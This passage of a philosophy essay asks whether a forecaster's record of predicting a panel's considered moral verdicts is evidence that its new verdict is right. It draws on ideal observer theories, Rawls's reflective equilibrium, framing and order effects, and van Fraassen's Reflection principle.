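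A score that stays at nineteen all year would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the panel's verdicts were sound from the start, or that nothing the members were shown could change their minds. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* gives the example of someone who says we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. If we proved that cockroaches were harmless, this person would probably still want to exterminate them, because the real source of the belief is disgust. On subjects like that, better information won't bring the panel closer to ideal judgement. So the defender should look mainly at verdicts the panel changed, and ask whether new facts and arguments caused the change.

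Sobel mentions a common complaint against theories of this kind, that we can't know much about what a highly idealized person would want. He uses it to defend these theories, since nobody rigging a theory to deliver the answers they already believed would choose one whose answers are so hard to find out. But the complaint is a problem for the adviser's defender, because a more demanding ideal makes it more plausible that idealized endorsement settles what is right while making a vote by twelve actual people weaker evidence of that endorsement.

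### Why idealize at all?

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) raises a different worry, about the first premise. He doubts that anyone who accepts the constitutive reading can explain why the people have to be idealized. We put a new battery in a watch because we want to know the time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong and a new battery wouldn't improve anything. Similarly, it makes sense to give people more information if their endorsement helps us find out what is right. But if their endorsement makes things right, it's not clear why we should prefer what they would endorse with more information to what they endorse now.

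The obvious reason to idealize is that theories based on actual endorsement give terrible results. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because we could invent any number of theories that fit our moral opinions, and adding idealization only to improve the fit is ad hoc. He allows that his objection has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. An adviser's defender could propose such a revision, but the adviser's listeners presumably wanted to know what is right in the ordinary sense.

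Sobel replies that the purpose of idealization is to make sure people respond to the thing itself and not to a mistaken picture of it. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage that she could never have with him. We can correct her with ordinary facts about what the marriage would be like, without any independent facts about what is good for her. Likewise, nobody running the ice cream test has to know in advance which flavour ought to win. Sobel also denies that a person's good must match what she already wants to be truly hers. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be very odd for them to refuse to ask on the grounds that the desires they'd form after hearing the answer wouldn't really be their own.

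Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's argument seems to me stronger than Enoch's for ice cream and marriages, but it covers only part of what the adviser's defender needs. Sobel confines it to a person's own good, though he thinks it also works for reasons for action. For moral verdicts, it justifies giving people information. If a panel member endorses a ban on cars without realizing that it would stop her disabled neighbour from getting to work, the ban she endorses is different from the actual one.

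It doesn't justify Firth's requirement that the observer have no personal stake. A shopkeeper could know exactly what the ban would be like and oppose it because he would lose customers. The natural reason to discount his opinion is that self-interest leads people away from the right answer, but that is what Enoch accuses idealizers of assuming. A defender might reply that an opinion isn't a moral one unless it is impartial. That's a reasonable use of the word "moral", but the shopkeeper could then ask why he should care about morality in particular.

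### Whether anyone could know enough

A fully informed person would have to know what each option is like, and several philosophers, including Connie Rosati and Sobel himself, have argued that nobody could know this about every option at once. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare her possible first kisses properly, a person would need to know what each would be like, but after one of them she can no longer experience another as a first kiss.

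Some moral questions raise the same difficulty. The family that asks a doctor to hide a diagnosis wants the patient to spend her last months in happy ignorance. A fully informed observer knows the diagnosis and knows that doctors sometimes hide a diagnosis, so it's hard to see how she could also know firsthand what it is like to suspect nothing. She could remember a time before she knew, or make herself forget for a while, but then her judgement might depend on which state she was in when we asked.

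This problem is more serious for a theory that requires perfect knowledge of experience than for the defender's practical purposes. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of dying patients, some of whom knew they were dying and some of whom didn't, probably understands enough to judge. If everyone with her experience reached the same verdict, we wouldn't worry much about what an all-knowing observer would add. But if experienced nurses disagreed, we couldn't settle the matter by appealing to such an observer, who may be impossible even in theory.

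Joe Carlsmith raises related worries in *On the limits of idealized values*. He had been inclined to accept that you should value what an idealized version of you would value, but he doubts that this standard has real authority unless we make strong empirical assumptions. One of his worries is that the standard is indeterminate. A person might settle on a different view of assisted dying if she read a hospice doctor's memoir before the case for it rather than after, and either view would be that of an informed version of her. Another worry is circularity. We could say that the right order is the one an idealized version of her would choose, but we'd first have to know which version that is.

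### Coherent people with terrible values

The hardest cases for Street's theory involve people who are informed and consistent but care about the wrong things. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He understands what suffering is like, and none of his other values conflicts with causing it. Street's theory implies that, from his standpoint, he has reason to torture people. Street accepts this, but thinks it is less shocking once we picture how different this Caligula would have to be from any real human being.

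Suppose an adviser had a perfect record of predicting which tortures this Caligula would endorse after calm reflection. Street would have to say that the adviser reliably identified what Caligula had reason to do, but most of us would hesitate to call it a moral expert. We might call it one if it predicted our own considered verdicts equally well, though it would be applying the same kind of skill to different people.

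*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), also by Chappell, discusses an odder character invented by Derek Parfit. This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he'll feel on a future Tuesday. He would book an agonizing operation for next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. In one version of the story, his preferences change at midnight, and when Tuesday comes he bitterly regrets the booking. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. An adviser could correctly predict that on Monday he will endorse the operation and on Tuesday he will condemn it, but the theory would still have to specify which day's judgment counts.

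A realist can say that Caligula is mistaken. Street answers that there are countless possible people with coherent but bizarre values, including one who cares only about counting blades of grass. If moral truth is independent of all these values, anyone who is sure that her own values match it is like someone who is sure she has won the New York Lottery. The realist can reply that the comparison assumes every set of values has about the same chance of being correct, and that nobody who thinks cruelty is wrong has any reason to grant that. This reply is fair, but it relies on the realist's own moral judgement, so it can't show a neutral listener that a panel's agreement tracks the truth.

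Real disagreements are less extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable evidence that people everywhere value things like fairness, loyalty and freedom from oppression, but they interpret these values differently and rank them differently when they conflict. So seven idealized members of the panel could easily endorse a ban on private cars while five rejected it. According to Firth and Smith, there would be no fact about whether the ban is right. Lewis might say that it depends on who "we" are. Street would say that it may be right from the standpoint of the seven and wrong from the standpoint of the five. The majority doesn't settle the question on any of these theories, although it did in the notary's count. With a panel of a hundred, votes of 55 to 45 on all nineteen endorsed verdicts would have earned the adviser the same score as unanimous votes. The margins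 would be better evidence of convergence than the score is, especially if they grew over the year.

Making rightness relative to each person's standpoint also makes it hard to say what the seven and the five disagree about. G. E. Moore made a similar objection to relativism in 1912. If I mean only that the ban fits my values, and you mean only that it doesn't fit yours, we could both be correct. According to the encyclopedia, people can still clash in their attitudes, as Charles Stevenson argued, but Moore's objection succeeds against anyone who tries to save moral knowledge by making it relative.

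Street asked what could make one community's sense of "good" better than another's if their words picked out different properties. The philosopher Timothy Williamson replied that both communities might be stating mind-independent truths about different things, and *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) sides with him. So the fact that two groups talk past each other doesn't show that the truth depends on anyone's mind. An adviser could then have an excellent record of predicting truths about what one community calls good, while someone from the other community could accept all of those truths and still not know whether to live by them.

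Street hopes that actual human beings are alike enough to avoid most of this, and that her theory will agree with common sense about the reasons they have. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* points out that vast numbers of people have sincerely believed that slavery was just. Street must say either that they were right by their own standards, which is a terrible conclusion, or that they were mistaken about what followed from their own values, in which case she owes us an explanation of how so many people made that mistake. If she is right that they were mistaken, then a people's considered verdicts can remain far from what their own values support for centuries, and a panel's verdicts after one year could be just as far off.

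### Knowing which verdicts are right without knowing why

A market researcher who hates ice cream could work out your favourite flavour from your shopping receipts. If your favourite is simply the flavour you'd choose after a fair tasting, she can know which it is without knowing what you like about it. On the constitutive reading, an adviser that reliably predicts idealized endorsement seems to be in the same position. It can know that the doctor shouldn't hide the diagnosis without understanding what is wrong with hiding it.

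But people who endorse that verdict do so because the patient has a right to decide how to spend the months she has left, not because idealized people would endorse it. The philosopher Nick Zangwill thinks that theories like Firth's can't make sense of someone who does her duty because it is her duty. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* replies to him. A defender of these theories can answer that the patient's right explains why idealized people would object to the doctor's conduct, and that their objection makes the conduct wrong. The adviser could know that they would object without knowing why.

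In practice, an adviser that predicts idealized endorsement would probably need to understand some of the explanation for it. There are no votes by idealized people to learn from, so an adviser that had only noticed which kinds of verdict tend to win would have no good basis for predicting how further facts and arguments would change people's verdicts. It would have to represent people's reasons and which of them rest on mistakes. The adviser need not be moved by those reasons itself, just as an anthropologist can understand the reasons behind a village's customs while rejecting them. Whether a listener loses something by accepting a verdict without the reasons is a separate question, which affects how far she should defer.

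What the listener can conclude about the twenty-first verdict therefore depends a good deal on how she reads the first premise. If she is a realist, she still needs separate evidence that the panel is a good judge of right and wrong. Running the panel for longer wouldn't be enough to provide it, because even idealized people might be wrong. If she thinks that idealized endorsement makes verdicts right, and that people like the panel's members would agree under ideal conditions, her uncertainty is about how far the panel still is from those conditions. Longer and better-run panels could reduce that uncertainty, though never remove it. Evidence that the adviser had predicted where the members' views were heading would then be evidence that its new verdict is right, at least for people like them.

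## The reply from reflective equilibrium

A defender of the adviser can claim that its record is evidence about which verdicts people would be justified in accepting, without taking sides on what makes a verdict right. Many moral philosophers think people are justified in accepting a verdict when it survives careful reflection, and the adviser has a good record of predicting which verdicts survive a year of it. John Rawls had already made later acceptance of a moral claim part of his method for testing it in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951).

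### Competent judges and considered judgements

Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable way to decide whose interests should come first when they conflict. In his view, the objectivity of ethics depends on whether such a method exists, not on what causes moral judgements or whether there are special moral entities for them to describe. His model is inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Logicians look for rules that fit the inferences careful investigators already make, and Rawls proposes to look for principles that fit the decisions of good moral judges.

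His "competent judge" needs only normal intelligence and knows roughly what an average intelligent adult knows, plus the facts of the case. He looks for reasons on each side, reconsiders his opinions when he hears new arguments, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He can also appreciate the interests at stake, because he has either shared them or can imagine having them. Someone judging the ban on private cars would have to consider a shopkeeper's sales and an asthmatic child's breathing as carefully as if both were his own.

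Competent judges can still judge badly when they are afraid or stand to gain, so Rawls relies only on their considered judgements. To make one, a judge must have nothing personally at stake and must decide a real conflict after looking into the facts and hearing everyone concerned. He must feel certain of his judgement, and other competent judges must generally have decided similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other and the rest don't know, none of their judgements counts.

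The adviser's panel meets some of these conditions, since its members had the facts, the arguments and plenty of time. But those who drive to work stood to lose from the car ban, and if the panel split seven to five, Rawls would be unlikely to accept the result as a considered judgement. The notary also didn't record how sure anyone felt. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks it's a mistake to demand confidence. Suppose one principle fits ten judgements you hold with little confidence, while a rival fits only one, which you are sure of. Counting only confident judgements would favour the rival by one to nil, although the ten weaker ones together may well outweigh it. A yes/no vote has the opposite fault of counting a hesitant yes as much as a confident one.

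Rawls then looks for what he calls an explication of the considered judgements, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same decisions. An explication has to be simple enough for an average competent person to use, and it should cover all the decisions with as few principles as possible, but it needn't describe what caused the judges' decisions. An adviser can forecast well without an explication. A program might predict the panel's votes from millions of numerical weights that nobody could use to decide a case, and a gossip might predict them from knowing which members follow whose lead.

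### How later acceptance tests a principle

Rawls's initial reason for accepting a principle is that it fits considered judgements, since the quirks of individual judges tend to cancel out over many cases. He adds three further tests. One is that competent judges must be able to come to accept the principle after free criticism and open discussion. Rawls hopes that some principles will win "free and willing allegiance" and that uncoerced opinion will gradually converge. Another is that the principle must settle moral disputes, including new ones, with results that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls compares this with an empirical theory's ability to predict facts that nobody knew before.

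Finally, the principle must sometimes prevail when it conflicts with a considered judgement. For example, people often blame someone for a character trait that he would have had even if he had chosen not to. If reminded of the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they frequently decide that they were wrong.

Rawls's account gives the adviser's defender a good deal of support. He looks for principles that can win acceptance, and a reliable forecast that competent judges will accept a principle after free discussion is evidence that it can.

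But Rawls tests principles, and the envelope contained only verdicts. If it had also contained three principles, with a derivation of each verdict from them, the panel's nineteen endorsements would have counted in favour of the principles, and a listener could have worked out the twenty-first verdict herself. As it is, the endorsements are evidence only of the adviser's skill at forecasting, and the listener has to ask the adviser for that verdict.

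*Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) explains why prediction is a good test in science. A theory that keeps making correct predictions seems to have captured the pattern in the observations. How far we should trust its next prediction also depends on how sure we are of those observations. Three principles in the envelope that correctly predicted the panel's votes would have captured a pattern in them, but we'd still need a reason to treat the votes as good observations of what is right.

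Rawls knew that judges and principles could support each other in a circle, so he doesn't define a competent judge by his conclusions. *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* (Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila, 2013) points out that we can assess a judge's competence without knowing his verdicts. Rawls also refuses to reserve competence for any race or class, which he considers a mark of ideology. This partly answers the Klansman who wanted a panel of citizens he thought decent, because he would have to choose them for qualities that generally help people find things out. But the Klansman could still argue about who is reasonable and whose interests call for sympathy.

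Rawls also requires a considered judgement to be intuitive, meaning that the judge doesn't reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. The judge can still think for a week and use everyday rules such as keeping promises. But if a panel member becomes a utilitarian during the year and votes for the car ban because she calculates that it will produce the most well-being, her vote can't be used to test utilitarianism. An adviser could predict such votes very accurately by finding out which books had most impressed the members.

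Rawls never really used the procedure. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila find that in his own illustrations he starts with ready-made principles and defends them mainly by appealing to other general beliefs, without first collecting any judges' decisions.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

*A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a looser method. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when her moral judgements and principles agree, after she has revised each in light of the other and of relevant arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow from wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, she finds principles that match her initial judgements and corrects only a few irregularities. To reach a wide one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about, for example, human psychology or personal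 identity. She may then revise any of her views, including her firmest convictions.

In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) use the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward and that taxes should provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that the American economic system is unjust, but sets this belief aside because she might hold it only out of envy.

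Oona compares the principle of maximizing total well-being with a principle of fair access, which lets people keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst off. She accepts determinism and thinks it rules out moral responsibility, which counts against the idea that people deserve things. But she trusts her ethical beliefs more than her metaphysical ones, so she chooses fair access. She then weakens her view on taxes, and now holds that they need only pay for education and healthcare.

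She could instead have given up her beliefs that hard work deserves a reward and that we shouldn't interfere with people's economic choices. The rest of her views would then have fitted the principle of maximizing well-being. An adviser forecasting her equilibrium would therefore have to predict which beliefs she would give up.

With the method in view, the defender can put her reply like this:

1. A verdict is justifiable if it would survive wide reflection.
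2. The adviser's record is good evidence that it can forecast what will survive wide reflection.
3. So its forecast that the twenty-first verdict will survive is evidence that the verdict is justifiable.

This asks for less than the argument from idealized endorsement. The defender needn't say that surviving reflection makes a verdict right, and a justifiable verdict can turn out to be false. Nor does she need people with perfect information, since actual people can get closer to a wide equilibrium by reading and arguing. (Rawls doubted that anyone could ever consider every relevant principle and argument.)

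She does have to get from votes to equilibria. An equilibrium normally belongs to one person, and a panel's majority can hold an incoherent set of views even when every member's views are coherent. Suppose twelve members vote as follows:

| Members | The ban would save lives | A city may ban cars if that would save lives | The city may ban cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | yes | yes | yes |
| Another four | yes | no | no |
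| The other four | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 8 to 4 | yes, 8 to 4 | no, 8 to 4 |

An adviser could forecast all three results correctly, yet no one could coherently accept all three. Some philosophers avoid this problem by treating the public's judgements as material for a philosopher's own reflection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one form of public reflective equilibrium. But if the panel's votes are only material, an adviser who forecasts them has not forecast the conclusions the philosopher will reach.

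A forecast of equilibrium also needs a clear test of whether someone has reached it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä count 256 ways of specifying the method. In many of these, they note, a person can reach equilibrium just by coming to believe that her principles and judgements agree, even if they don't. The adviser's forecast might then count as a success even if the panel only felt it had thought things through.

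### Describing a view and deciding what to think

R. M. Hare, reviewing *A Theory of Justice* in 1973, complained that the book made a moral view's correctness depend on whether Rawls and his readers agreed about it. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that a moral theory isn't valid just because it matches people's considered judgements. In a passage that Kauppinen and Hirvelä quote, he suggests that those judgements may come from "discarded religious systems", warped attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. He would rather start again from something close to self-evident axioms.

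Singer was defending the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick against Rawls's reading of him. Skelton (2010) writes in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that Sidgwick expects the moral philosopher to tell people "what they ought to think, rather than what they do think". Skelton adds that, for Sidgwick, agreement seems not to count in favour of a belief. If someone whose judgement seems as good as mine rejects what I find self-evident, I should be less confident, but if she accepts it, I only avoid that doubt. On this view, a forecast that the panel will endorse a verdict could remove a reason to doubt it without giving any reason to believe it.

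Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that we can't dismiss some moral judgements as distorted without relying on others. Someone who discounts our reluctance to harm people at close range, for instance, has to assume that distance makes no moral difference. Axioms aren't obviously safer, since Sidgwick himself admitted that people often find things self-evident that later turn out to be false. This is a good defence of using considered judgements as evidence, but it doesn't answer Hare and Singer if the defender also takes validity to be nothing more than agreement with those judgements.

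In *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1974), Rawls proposed to set aside the question of moral truth and study the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions. He called this "a kind of psychology", which gives the sceptic some support. If the method is only that, an adviser that forecasts equilibria is just a good psychologist, as the sceptic claims.

T. M. Scanlon answered in 2003 that we can use reflective equilibrium either to describe what somebody thinks or to decide what to think ourselves. A historian might use it to describe a dead statesman's conception of justice, by finding principles that fit his speeches and asking how he would have handled conflicts between them. She needn't agree with his conception. Someone deciding what to think about justice goes through similar steps, but keeps a judgement because it still seems correct to her, rather than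 because she already holds it.

The defender's reply switches between these two uses. When someone is deciding what to think, surviving reflection plausibly helps to justify a verdict, because she has considered the objections and found answers that seem good. But the adviser's record concerns description. The adviser can tell which verdicts people will still hold after reflection, but may not know whether their answers to the objections were good.

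Scanlon wouldn't accept the defender's first premise without qualification either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that we can accept that a well-informed person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without concluding that she is justified in accepting the principles she ends up with. To decide whether she is justified, we'd have to look at the judgements she started from and the choices she made along the way.

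### Coherent mistakes

In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett used the gambler's fallacy to attack the view that a rule of inference is justified if it agrees with the inferences people are willing to make. A gambler commits this fallacy if he sees a fair coin land tails five times in a row and bets on heads because he thinks heads is due. Five tails followed by a head is as likely as six tails, at 1 in 64, so the next toss is still equally likely to land heads or tails. Many gamblers accept both such bets and the general rule behind them. Stich and Nisbett also quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the fallacy as sound reasoning.

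An adviser could have a perfect record of predicting which bets such gamblers will endorse on reflection. That record would be useful to a casino, but it wouldn't be a reason for anyone to place a bet.

The natural answer is that these gamblers have reached only a narrow equilibrium. Most would probably give up the rule if they studied probability and recorded the results of a few thousand tosses. That seems right, but they would be checking the rule against observed results, and a panel that has reflected badly about hiding diagnoses has no such results to check. Stich and Nisbett themselves suggested looking to the equilibrium that experts reach, but in ethics this brings back Cholbi's problem of identifying the experts.

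Cummins makes a related objection using the example of Galileo's telescope. People who doubted what it showed in the sky could point it at something distant on earth, then walk over and look. Moral intuitions have no such independent check, as McGrath complained, and if we had one we wouldn't need the intuitions. One reply, in the spirit of Sliwa's, is that the person who walks over still relies on her eyes. But she can also touch what she sees and test whether it bears her weight. Moral intuitions can be compared with one another, but they may share the same faults.

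Kauppinen and Hirvelä think the best version of the method concedes part of this. Considered judgements must have some credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. Agreement among people works similarly. Suppose twelve judges decide independently and all endorse a verdict. If each endorses right verdicts 60 percent of the time and wrong ones 40 percent of the time, their agreement favours the verdict by:

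(0.6 / 0.4)¹² ≈ 130 to 1

If each judge is no more accurate than a coin toss, the ratio is 1 to 1 however many judges agree. If the two percentages are swapped, their unanimous endorsement is strong evidence that the verdict is wrong. In practice, twelve people who grew up in the same country and read the same books aren't independent, so even good judges would provide much weaker evidence than 130 to 1.

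Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine someone whose considered judgements include the judgement that he ought to kill people at random. He follows the method impeccably and still believes this in equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath object that his belief is unreasonable even though he has done everything the method requires. They don't object that different people can reach different equilibria, since a realist never expected a method that guarantees the truth. Yuri Cath replied that one such judgement would hardly survive among ordinary ones, so the man would need to start with a whole set of terrible beliefs. It is then less obvious that he is unreasonable as well as badly wrong.

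As with Caligula, correctly predicting what this man will endorse gives nobody else a reason to agree with him. So the defender should restrict her claim to people who start from mostly sensible judgements. This restriction is reasonable, but a listener has to use her own moral judgement to apply it.

### When the end point depends on the wording

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether irrelevant features of a question affect professional philosophers' answers. Academics from other fields served as a comparison group. Some questions came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person. Participants saw the cases in different orders.

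Another question was a version of a well-known problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. Some read that one programme will certainly save 200 people, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so 400 people will certainly die under the safe one. In the 1981 study, 72 percent of participants chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, but only 22 percent did when they read about deaths.

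Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order and wording substantially affected philosophers' answers, at least as much as those of other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions or descriptions of the case in the meantime didn't reduce the effects, and neither did expertise on the topics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed these findings.

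Pausing to think during an experiment is a poor substitute for a year of argument. Anyone who compares the two versions of the disease problem can work out that they describe the same programmes. Defenders of wide equilibrium also recommend using psychological findings like these to correct for bias. But recognising that the programmes are the same gives a person a reason only to answer both versions in the same way, and she may keep whichever answer she gave first.

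An earlier study by the same researchers, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), suggests that something similar can happen with principles. The order in which philosophers saw a set of cases substantially influenced which general moral principles they later endorsed. Someone could therefore reach full coherence by adjusting her principles to fit the order in which she happened to see the cases.

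Suppose two panels receive the same material in opposite orders and end up disagreeing on 20 of 100 verdicts. One panel must be wrong about each of those 20, assuming that every verdict is either right or not. If u is the share of verdicts on which the two panels disagree, then:

highest possible average accuracy of the panels = 1 − u/2

Here that comes to 90 percent. Suppose an adviser knows exactly which verdicts each order would produce, but must submit its forecasts for one panel before a coin toss decides which order that panel gets. It will be right about the 80 stable verdicts and, on average, half of the other 20, which makes 90. If it learns the order beforehand, it can get all 100, but the extra ten come from information that has no bearing on what is right.

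The order in which people hear arguments can change individual verdicts without changing a panel's vote. If 95 percent of people endorse a verdict when they hear one argument first and 85 percent when they hear another first, almost any panel will endorse it either way. Order effects matter most in close votes, which are also the votes that make a forecasting record impressive.

### A forecast that you will change your mind

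Hannah is sure that it's wrong to pay people to donate a kidney. An adviser with a good record tells her that she would abandon this conviction after a year of wide reflection, but gives no reasons. She might treat the forecast as a consideration in deciding whether such payments are wrong, or only as information about how her reflection would go.

Much depends on how far reflection can change a person's views. Knight discusses Michael DePaul's contrast between a conservative and a radical version of reflective equilibrium. In the conservative version, a person revises her judgements only to remove conflicts among them, and she revises the ones she was initially less committed to. DePaul remarks that "perhaps a machine" could do this. If Hannah reflects this way, the forecast implies that her present beliefs already conflict. For example, she may also think it's fine to pay miners extra for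 dangerous work. The forecast then gives her a good reason to look for the conflict, much as she would recheck her figures if an accountant told her they didn't add up.

DePaul and Knight both prefer the radical version, in which reflection can overturn a judgement however committed to it Hannah was, and experiences other than argument can legitimately change her mind. Knight suggests that a film about people whose lives are very unlike the viewer's might correct a bias. Hannah might change her view after meeting a man who sold a kidney to pay for his daughter's schooling. The forecast would then be about the effect of an experience she hasn't had yet. It needn't mean that she is mistaken now, and she can't tell beforehand whether the meeting would correct a bias or create one.

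She also has to avoid counting the same support twice. Norman Daniels noticed a similar danger within reflective equilibrium. A background theory adds nothing to the case for a moral principle if the only support for the theory comes from the very judgements that already support the principle. Daniels therefore requires the theory to have some independent support. If the adviser's forecast is accurate because Hannah will find certain arguments convincing, its support for the new view comes from those arguments. Let W be the claim that paying donors is wrong, R the arguments once she has understood and properly weighed them, and F the forecast. Then:

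Pr(W | R and F) = Pr(W | R)

The forecast may reasonably affect her confidence before she knows the arguments. Once she knows them, it shouldn't count as another argument, though it might still matter if she doubted that she had weighed them properly.

The forecast could also interfere with the reflection it predicts. If Hannah gives up her conviction because the adviser's record impresses her, the forecast will come true even if she would have kept the conviction on her own. The panel avoided this problem by never seeing the list.

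Hannah can use the forecast in her reflection as a fact about her own psychology, but what it supports depends on why she would change her mind, which she can't learn from the forecast alone. She has a reason to reconsider now if she would change it after learning that paid donors understand the risks much better than she had assumed, but a reason to be on her guard if her friends would wear her down over a year of dinners.

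If she can rule out the bad explanations, she has evidence that a good argument for the new view exists, but she still doesn't have the argument. She is like a mathematician who hears from a reliable colleague that someone has proved a conjecture. The mathematician can reasonably believe the conjecture, but she can't explain to her students why it is true or tell whether the proof would cover a slightly different case.

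Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that reflective equilibrium may be best understood as a method of inquiry that gives people moral understanding and the ability to justify their convictions to others. A forecast gives Hannah neither. If she sat on a hospital committee and proposed allowing the payments, the other members could fairly ask why, and it would be odd for her to answer only that she was going to change her mind.

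The comparison with mathematics also gives the adviser rather too much credit. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so when they accept one, that is good evidence that it is valid. But the adviser has predicted only that Hannah will find something convincing.

When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon recommends finding out where they diverged and asking which of them made the better decision at that point. Hannah could do the same with her predicted self if the adviser told her which argument would change her mind and which belief she would give up. She could then weigh the argument now, and the adviser's record of accurate predictions would matter much less. If the adviser can't tell her, she has to decide how far to trust a later self whose reasons she hasn't heard.

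## When a forecast of one's later judgement is a reason to accept it now

Someone who knows she'll think a sofa is too big once she has measured the room already has good reason to think so. But someone who knows that after four glasses of wine she'll think she is fit to drive has no reason to think so now. Hannah, who is sure it's wrong to pay kidney donors and has heard that a year of reflection will change her mind, has to work out which of these cases hers resembles.

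### The Reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general rule for such cases, which he called Reflection. Let P₀(A) be a person's present probability for a claim A, meaning how confident she is of it on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P₁(A) be her probability for it at some later time. Then:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

The vertical bar means "given that". Supposing that she will later be 80 percent confident of something, she should be 80 percent confident of it now. If she doesn't know what she will think later, her present confidence should be the average of her possible later levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each is.

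Suppose Hannah is about to read a large survey of people who have sold a kidney. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that most of them regret it, which would leave her 90 percent confident that paying donors is wrong. If most don't, she will be 40 percent confident. Reflection requires her to be 65 percent confident today. If she is 95 percent confident, she knows she will become less confident whatever the survey finds, which is a reason to be less confident now.

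The rule is plausible here because Hannah's confidence will change only through learning something. If she reasons well, her confidence after reading a result will be the confidence she already has supposing that result. (Philosophers call this conditionalization.) It follows by arithmetic that her possible later levels of confidence, weighted by how likely she now thinks each result is, average to her present confidence. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves a qualified version of the rule for people who are certain that they will change their minds only in this way, and only on true evidence.

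Van Fraassen defended the unqualified version with a Dutch book argument, which shows that a bookmaker could take money for certain from anyone who broke the rule. Suppose Hannah thinks there is a 50 percent chance that in a year she'll be exactly 40 percent confident that payments would increase the number of donated kidneys. Today, even on the supposition that she will be, she is 90 percent confident that payments would increase the number. A bookmaker sells her a 90-cent ticket that pays a dollar if they would, refundable if her later confidence isn't 40 percent. He also offers her an even-odds bet today that pays her 25 cents if her later confidence is 40 percent and costs her 25 cents if it isn't. If it is, he buys the ticket back for 40 cents, which she will then think a fair price, so she loses 50 cents on the ticket and wins 25 cents on the bet. If it isn't, he refunds the ticket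 and she loses 25 cents on the bet. She loses 25 cents either way.

But a bookmaker could play the same trick on someone who expects a drug to confuse her, by selling her tickets while she is sober and trading with her again once she is confused. Her losses wouldn't show that her sober beliefs conflict with one another. Briggs concludes that the argument exposes only "self-doubt", a person's suspicion that her own beliefs will go wrong, which may be reasonable.

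### Drugs, forgetting and a persuasive magician

In 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you will take it tomorrow, the Reflection principle requires you to be 99 percent confident today that you can fly, which is absurd. Forgetting creates a similar problem. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget this meal, but to remember that you have spaghetti for dinner one night in ten. Your later confidence that you had spaghetti tonight will be 10 percent, but you should be nearly certain now because you can see the plate in front of you.

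Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as being about learning, or changes of belief that are improvements. On that reading the drug isn't a counterexample, but Hannah can't apply the principle until she knows that her change of mind would be an improvement.

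Briggs also gives a version for people who expect to do somewhat worse than perfect reasoners:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − D

D is the amount by which the person expects x to exceed what her evidence will support. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90 percent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that you will completely believe whatever he says. If he reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a further 5 percent chance that he is guessing and happens to be right. You should therefore be 95 percent confident of heads, supposing that he will convince you of it, so D is 0.05. With the flying drug, D is large enough to cancel the effect of the forecast, so your confidence should stay as it was.

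D can also be zero for someone who makes mistakes, provided she is as likely to overrate her evidence as to underrate it. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock call such a reasoner "Rational Joe". Briggs points out that most of us are unlike Rational Joe, because we know of faults in our thinking that we can't correct. In moral matters these faults often bias us in one direction. A landlord who expects to conclude after long thought that rent control is unjust should suspect that his D is well above zero.

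Two more of Briggs's cases are closer to Hannah's. One comes from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now, before the contrary evidence arrives, as long as she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. Similarly, if people as sure as Hannah usually meet a good objection within a year, Hannah should be less sure today, even though she hasn't heard the objection.

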